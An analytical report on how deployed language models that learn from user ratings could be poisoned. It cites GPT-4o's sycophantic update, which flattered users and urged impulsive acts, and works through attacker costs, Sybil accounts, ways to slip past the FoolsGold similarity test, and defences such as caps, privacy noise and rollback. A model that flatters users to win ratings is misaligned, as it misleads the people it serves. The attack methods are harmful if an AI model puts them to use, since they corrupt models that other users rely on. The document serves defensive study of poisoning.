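The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions. The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

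We can use the same reward to estimate what an attacker would need. Suppose the model shows a bad suggestion 500 times a day in some unusual piece of code, and honest programmers accept it 10% of the time. The expected reward is −0.15, so training should remove the suggestion. If hostile accounts see it another 100 times a day and always accept it, the acceptance rate rises to 25%, and any further hostile acceptances make the suggestion worth showing. Those 100 requests would be a tiny fraction of the 400 million. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and Cursor doesn't say in its account whether it limits how much one user can contribute.

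Outsiders can sometimes discover how such products work, but usually not how companies train them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a filter with 11 features to decide whether to show a suggestion. Outsiders still did not know what the filter had been trained to predict.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented failure involving user ratings also had no attacker. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI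 put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

That account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more careful about the cause. The update had combined the new reward signal from users' ratings with other changes, such as better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

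For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If each signal supplies half of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If the ratings' share rises above two-thirds, the flattering answer scores higher, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

OpenAI published no experiment that separated the ratings from the other changes, so the episode doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the problem. It is stronger evidence that release checks can miss such a problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery, and it released the new version because of the positive results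 from users.

The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to seek. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Hostile raters with enough accounts in the trial group could exploit the same weakness.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first two changes would help prevent a repeat of this failure, but none of the three would reliably reveal a backdoor that activates only after a rare phrase. The flattery was visible in ordinary conversations, and it still reached an enormous number of people before OpenAI withdrew it.

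### Users who meant harm

Spam filters provide clearer evidence that people attack deployed systems through feedback. Gmail's filter learns from users who mark messages as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts show that attackers are willing to do this at scale, but he doesn't say whether any of them succeeded.

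Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional one less weight. If 1,000 hostile accounts each send 1,000 reports, a limit of ten per account reduces a million false reports to 10,000. He also recommends comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a test on a fixed set of known spam and ordinary mail. This test would catch a filter that fails broadly, but it could easily miss one that had learned to let through mail from one new sender.

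Limits per account encourage attackers to get more accounts. Bursztein attributes the busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses largely to the widespread use of such limits. He also reports that in 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its position in app stores. The ratings may not have been used to train a model, but poisoning one that way would also take a public rating button and many people willing to misuse it.

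A decade earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had used poisoning to make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless in experiments where the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Their academic work was independent of any email company, but they didn't have to overcome anything like Gmail's other defences. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who corrupts one part still has to get past the rest.

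Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less informative example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. However, many of the worst messages appeared because people told Tay to repeat what they had typed, which requires no learning. Some other offensive replies were not simple repetition, so earlier conversations may have influenced them. Microsoft's explanation did not establish whether users had changed the underlying model, so Tay is poor evidence that a few hostile users can retrain a chatbot in a day.

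Meta expected hostile users when it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the American public in August 2022. Its researchers studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful people and trolls, first on a benchmark and then on conversations from real users. They found that judging a user's whole record generally worked better than judging each message separately.

Suppose 10% of users are trolls who give false ratings 80% of the time, while everyone else gives them by mistake 10% of the time. A single false rating is slightly more likely to come from an honest user than from a troll, but a user who gives eight false ratings out of ten is almost certainly a troll. An attacker who bought a thousand accounts and rated one answer from each would not leave a record of repeated false ratings on any account.

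## Which federated defences carry over to learning from user interactions

To stop an attacker who spreads false ratings over a thousand accounts, a company has to compare the accounts or limit the ratings' combined effect. Federated learning has defences of both kinds, but most assume a server that receives a separate update from each client and can't see the data behind it. A company that trains on its own users' conversations can usually see the data but doesn't receive a separate update from each user.

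### What changes when one company holds the data

A company that holds the conversations can search them for odd prompts, count each person's ratings and later remove an attacker's examples. Its users can only poison data, which was the weaker attack in most of the simulations.

Other changes help the attacker. Accounts are easy to create, and training never ends, so attackers can watch how the model responds and adjust their attacks. Bose and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees against poisoning covered only attackers who corrupt a fixed dataset once.

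Finally, examples from many users share a batch. To train on *b* ratings at once, ordinary software computes only their average gradient,

$$g = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(\theta; x_i),$$

and never produces the separate updates that a federated server would compare. The table gives a verdict on each defence, with the reasons below.

| Defence | Usable in central training? | Main limit |
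|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging | Only with separate gradients for users or groups | Blocks honest learning about rare subjects, or blocks little |
| Norm clipping | Yes, with extra computation | Users can't send enlarged updates anyway |
| Cap on each user's ratings | Yes, and the company can enforce it | Attackers open more accounts |
| FoolsGold's similarity test | Yes, if adapted to compare text and behaviour | Penalises honest users who agree |
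| User-level differential privacy | Yes | Less accurate models, and almost no guarantee against hundreds of accounts |
| Trusted reference data | Yes, more easily than on phones | Protects only the behaviour it covers |
| Secure aggregation | Little reason to use it | The company already has the data |

### Robust averaging

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum need separate updates to compare. A company could compute one gradient per user, but these can take up a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 take up 16 terabytes. If the company trains only an adapter of 3.4 million weights, 1,000 gradients take up about 7 gigabytes, so storage is a problem mainly for companies that train the whole model.

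A bigger problem is that the median would also discard what small groups of honest users teach the model. Suppose a company divides a million ratings, one per user, into 1,000 random groups and takes the median of the groups' gradients. If 200 attackers rate answers about wags, the invented animal from the feedback experiments, their ratings reach at most 200 groups. For a weight that matters only to questions about wags, the other 800 or more groups have a gradient of 0, so the median is 0 and the attack fails. For the same reason, ratings from 200 honest doctors on answers about a rare disease would have no effect.

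Most weights in a language model probably affect many subjects. For those weights, the groups' gradients already vary because users talk about different things. The median would then give little protection, because a small push in 200 groups moves the median about as far as it moves the average.

Theory also suggests that robust rules will help less here. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when attackers can corrupt only the labels on their data and clients' data differ enough, no method can improve on the plain average's error by more than a constant factor. A false thumbs-up on a prompt that somebody else wrote is much like a corrupted label. The theorem doesn't cover the coin-flip attack, because the attacker also chooses the prompt.

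### Clipping and caps on each user

Norm clipping is less useful here than in federated learning, since users don't write their own updates. It can still stop a few people with many long conversations from dominating a batch. To do this, the company needs each user's gradient, but only one at a time. It can clip the gradient, add it to a running total and delete it.

A cap on how many examples each person contributes is more useful, and the company can enforce it itself. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) report some data on the drawbacks of caps. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 125 million weights, on about 240,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron. Half of the senders had written at most two of the emails, but one had written 5,049. A cap of ten would reduce that sender's influence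 by a factor of about 500.

Without privacy noise, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 19.5 when the researchers took ten emails from each sender, 19.9 with five and 23.0 with two. Lowering the cap from ten to five therefore did little harm, but lowering it to two made the model noticeably worse. A chat company with far more users might be able to use a stricter cap, because it would still have plenty of examples.

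### Counts against shares

The reassuring results on federated learning are for attackers who control a tiny share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, assume 0.01% for crafted updates or 0.1% for poisoned data. If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, those shares are 120,000 and 1.2 million accounts.

Hillel and colleagues used only 200 poisoned ratings in most of their tests, and 100 were enough to produce a statistically significant effect with false financial news. Without a limit on ratings per account, one person could supply all of them from a single account. With a limit of one rating per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts, but 0.01% of ChatGPT's users is still 600 times as many. Even at $25 each, the price given earlier for a cheap phone, 200 accounts would cost $5,000, and free accounts probably cost much less.

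So a defence that works when 0.01% of users are malicious could still miss an attack that needs far fewer malicious users. This is the main reason not to apply the federated results directly to chat assistants.

However, it doesn't prove that 200 accounts could poison ChatGPT. The largest clean pool in the relevant tests had about 10,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 1% of the total. Among 100 million ratings, they would make up 0.0001%. Souly and colleagues' evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share came from tests in which attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves, and the feedback attacks mostly failed to plant false facts in open-ended answers.

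Training on a random sample of the ratings makes the attacker's share of the users important again, even if the model responds to the number of poisoned examples. Suppose the company collects 100 million ratings and trains on a random million. Only about 2 of the attacker's 200 ratings would be included. To get 200 into the training set, the attacker would need about 20,000 accounts, or 0.02% of the ratings. The protection weakens if the company trains on a new sample every few hours and the effects build up. It could also disappear if the company prefers unusual prompts because they seem more informative, since an attacker can easily write them.

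A company could test this by planting a harmless false fact in its own ratings and measuring how many poisoned ratings it takes for the model to learn it, as the number of clean ratings varies. No one has published such a test with millions of clean ratings, so the number needed to poison a large chat assistant is unknown.

### Sybil accounts and the similarity test

Most defences count accounts, although the company wants to count people. One person can exploit this by creating many accounts, known as Sybil accounts. A person with 200 accounts can still submit 200 ratings under a cap of one per account, and gets 200 votes in a majority vote.

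*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that one or two attackers can poison a small federated system. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and the attackers trained on 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacker, the shared model classified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, the rate rose to 96%, because the attackers outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

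Their defence, FoolsGold, looks for clients that are too similar. Sybils work towards the same goal, so their updates should point in nearly the same direction, while honest clients with different data should differ more. The server adds up each client's past updates and finds the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between clients *i* and *j*, client *i*'s initial weight is

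$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j\ne i} s_{ij}.$$

The server then divides all the weights by the largest one and applies a function that pushes low values to 0 and high values to 1. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other, while no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 with anyone. The Sybils start with a weight of 0.05 and the honest clients with 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the Sybils about 0.06 and the honest clients 1, and the function then reduces the Sybils' weight to 0.

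FoolsGold doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, so it can work even when they are the majority. In a test on handwritten digits, it stopped an attack by 990 Sybils when there were only ten honest clients. No robust average can give any guarantee in that case.

Comparing accounts with each other is attractive for a company whose attackers use each account only once. A single account that upvotes a claim about wags looks harmless, but 200 accounts that all upvote it look suspicious together. The company could compare their prompts, ratings, sign-up times and network addresses as well as their gradients.

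The test can fail when honest users agree. Suppose two honest users have a similarity of 0.8 because they both ask about the same tax form and upvote the same correct answer. Their initial weights are 0.2. If a third user is unlike anyone else and has a weight of 0.8, rescaling raises the first two weights to 0.25 each, and the last step reduces them to 0, so the server discards both users' updates and keeps the third user's.

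FoolsGold includes a correction for honest clients, called pardoning. It helps an honest client who resembles a Sybil, as long as that Sybil resembles another Sybil more closely. It doesn't help two honest clients who resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, because the correction depends on the ratio of the two clients' highest similarities, which in this case is 1.

In Fung and colleagues' tests on images, honest clients with overlapping data caused less trouble than this example suggests. Even when all the honest clients drew their data from the same mix, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, because random batches made honest updates differ. But in a test on network traffic, the server wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with a lone attacker. When the researchers compared only about 1% of the weights, honest clients also appeared to collude. Such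 mistakes might be more common with ratings than with images, since thousands of people can ask the same popular question and like the same answer.

FoolsGold also misses an attacker who uses only one account, since there is no second account to compare it with. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence such as Multi-Krum.

Sybils who know about the similarity test can try to look different. If two of them want to push the model by (1, 0), one can send (1, 5) and the other (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, but the two updates still add up to (2, 0). Fung and colleagues counter this by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output. Clipping each update to a length of 1 would also help, because it would shrink each Sybil's push in the intended direction from 1 to about 0.2.

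A chat user can't add numbers to a gradient, but can get a similar effect by mixing honest ratings of ordinary answers with the false ones. Fung and colleagues also tested Sybils that held back whenever their histories became too similar. At a very cautious setting, these Sybils got past the defence, but the attack needed at least ten of them for every honest client who opposed them. An attacker would therefore need many more accounts to target a popular subject than an invented animal, because no honest user would ask about the animal and rate against the attack.

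FoolsGold is also hard to scale. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that its computation grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store all their histories. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so a company would need an approximate search that compares only accounts likely to be similar.

### What user-level privacy costs

A company that trains centrally can provide user-level differential privacy without relying on anyone's phone, because it does the clipping itself and no attacker can skip it. Central training also has no hostile clients who send whatever they like, whereas federated learning can. The definition that Xiang and colleagues use for federated learning only limits the effect of changing an honest client's data, so it gives less assurance about hostile clients.

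This protection makes the model less accurate. Chua and colleagues measured the effect on the Enron emails and on a collection of book summaries, where they protected each book instead of each person. The table gives their results as perplexity.

| Privacy level | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.5 | 35.08 | 27.43 |
| *ε* = 1 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| *ε* = 3 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| *ε* = 8 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
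| No privacy | 18.64 | 24.12 |

For the emails, even the weak guarantee of *ε* = 8 raised perplexity by about half. The loss of quality on book summaries looks smaller, but the score barely changes as the privacy guarantee weakens. With only about 180 books, the private models may have learned little from the summaries at any of these privacy levels.

About 18,000 people sent the emails. A popular chat assistant has far more users, so a company running one might lose less accuracy. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also warned that the loss can be large when there are few users.

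In theory, one method needs less noise when users' gradients are close together. It discards the outliers and adds noise in proportion to the distance between the remaining gradients. Chua and colleagues calculated that this would help only if that distance were less than a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data, the two were about equal, so real users differed too much from one another for the method to work. Heterogeneity causes the same problem for robust averaging.

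Larger models offer encouraging but less direct evidence. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. The paper says such models are still less useful than those trained without differential privacy, but that the gap can be narrowed systematically. The protection it describes covers individual data points, which is weaker than protecting everything one person contributes.

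Preference tuning has been harder to make private. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) tested methods that protect a single comparison between two answers. Two existing approaches had win rates of only about 52% to 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's own method, which makes only the reward model private, predicted people's preferences correctly 59% of the time at *ε* = 0.5. Win rate and prediction accuracy aren't quite the same measurement, but none of the three results is impressive.

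Protecting all of a person's ratings is harder still. One simple method randomly flips some ratings before training. According to *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), with *n* users who each give *m* ratings, and a reward model with *d* weights, the error of this method is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}.$$

If each person gives 100 ratings instead of one, the error becomes ten times larger, even though the company has 100 times as much data. The paper proposes a method with a smaller error, but it protects only the ratings, not the conversations they refer to.

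A more basic problem with user-level privacy as a defence against Sybils is that its guarantee weakens with every extra attacker. With 200 accounts and *ε* = 0.5, the lowest value Chua and colleagues tested, the bound allows attackers to multiply the probability of an unwanted outcome by *e*<sup>100</sup>, so it guarantees nothing. The clipping and noise might still weaken a real attack, but a company should adopt user-level privacy mainly to protect its users' secrets.

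### Trusted reference data

FLTrust requires a federated server to collect a small clean dataset, which can be difficult when the server never sees what users type. A chat company can pay people to write and check such a dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to use such data when a customer uploads examples to fine-tune a language model and some of the examples are harmful.

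A-GEM compares the gradient from the customer's data with a gradient from stored safety examples. If they conflict, it removes only the conflicting part of the customer's gradient. For example, if the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the customer's is (3, −2), A-GEM changes the customer's to (3, 0). FLTrust would discard the whole update because the cosine between the two gradients is negative. A-GEM therefore keeps more of an honest user's update when their data conflict slightly with the reference set.

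The method that worked best, DER, stores each safety prompt *x* together with *z*, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token before fine-tuning. It then trains the new weights *θ* to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the error on the customer's data. The second increases as the new model's scores *f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) on the safety prompts move away from the old ones, and *λ* sets the weight of this second term. Alssum and colleagues tested methods of this kind on three model families and three tasks. They report that all of the methods left models less willing to answer harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning did, and that DER also kept the models useful for the customer's task.

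This should transfer well to learning from conversations, because the company controls the training in both cases. But it protects only what the company included in the reference data. In the A-GEM example, a false claim about wags might have a gradient of (3, 0), which doesn't conflict with the safety examples, so the method would leave it unchanged. Reference data can help a model keep refusing dangerous requests, but it can't cover every fact that someone might falsify.

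### Secure aggregation

If a company already stores the conversations, hiding the gradients it computes from them adds no privacy and prevents it from tracing a bad change to particular accounts. If it would rather not read the conversations, it could train inside trusted hardware, as Google does for its keyboard, and build the caps and filters into the program that runs there.

### Filters and agreement between users

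Reading the data allows much more specific checks than comparing updates. A code scanner could reject every upvoted program containing `verify=False`, the insecure setting from the feedback experiments. This would also remove some legitimate test code, but that loss seems minor. A filter could also reject conversations in which the user dictates two possible answers and tells the model to choose between them.

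Attackers can then look for prompts that the filter misses. Filters that use another language model can also let subtler misconduct through, which training then rewards, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

A company could also require several unrelated users to approve an answer before the model learns from it. If 1% of raters are hostile and the company picks three raters at random for each answer, all three will be hostile about once in a million times. This protection disappears if the attacker can choose which answers to rate, because the attacker's own accounts may be the only ones asking about a rare topic. The company therefore has to choose the raters itself, perhaps showing them a similar question with the private details removed.

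This approach conflicts with FoolsGold, which treats agreement as a warning sign. Agreement is good evidence only if the accounts belong to different people. Payment records or long histories of normal use can help a company tell whether they do, although an attacker who takes over real people's accounts gets their records and histories too. Agreement also can't correct errors that users never see, like those in Kongsilp's customer-service test.

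### Tests, rollback and delay

A company can test each new model before releasing it, whatever aggregation method it used. Such tests work well for behaviour that appears often, but a backdoor that affects one conversation in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test on 10,000 random conversations.

Because the company holds the training data, it could run a better test. It could group the prompts it has just trained on by subject, ask the old and new models about each subject, and have someone review the largest changes. If many users had suddenly started writing about wags, the questions would include "What is a wag?" Many of the changes would be intended improvements, so reviewers would have a lot to read, and they would have little time if the model updated every five hours. An attacker could also spread the poison across many subjects so that it didn't form a group.

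Rollback limits the damage once someone notices a problem. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. If a company has kept its old models and records of who contributed what, it can return to the last good version, delete the hostile ratings and train again. Honest users' conversations with the poisoned versions are also suspect, since those users may have approved bad answers that the attack produced. Rolling back the model doesn't repair the insecure code that people have already copied into their own programs.

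A company can also wait before training on new ratings, which gives it time to catch fake accounts. If it found 10% of the remaining fake accounts each day, about 8 of 200 would be left after 30 days, and an attacker who wanted 200 to survive would have to start with about 4,700. Real attackers would probably learn which accounts survive, so the benefit could be smaller.

Delaying releases makes it harder for attackers to adapt. A company that releases a model every five hours gives attackers about 1,750 chances a year to see what worked, compared with 12 for monthly releases. However, companies such as Cursor want to train on conversations with the current model, and month-old data would be much less useful for that.

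### A separate adapter for each customer

The most reliable way to stop one user from poisoning another's model is to keep what the model learns from each of them separate. A provider can freeze the main weights and train an adapter for each user or organisation. The server loads the right adapter for each request, so thousands of customers can share one main model. An attacker who upvotes false answers corrupts only their own adapter, and a company's confidential information doesn't end up in weights that its competitors use.

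Storing one adapter per organisation is manageable. At two bytes per weight, an adapter with 3.4 million weights takes up about 7 megabytes, so a million of them need about 7 terabytes. An adapter for each of 1.2 billion users would need about 8,000 terabytes, and most individuals would provide too little data to train one well. A hostile employee can still poison the adapter that everyone in their organisation uses, and in a team of 50 that person makes up 2% of the users.

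The larger drawback of fully separate adapters is the loss of shared learning. A mistake that one hospital has corrected could continue at every other. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that deployment reveals the most valuable information a model could learn from, such as what people use it for and which mistakes it tends to make. On that view, what a model learns at work needs to go back into the shared weights.

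A compromise would be to let each organisation's adapter learn quickly and add something to the shared model only after many organisations have learned it independently. The company would then have a separate update from each organisation and could again use a median or trimmed mean. Paying organisations are also harder to fake than free accounts. But a median or trimmed mean would still treat a lesson that only three hospitals need the same as one that three attackers invented.
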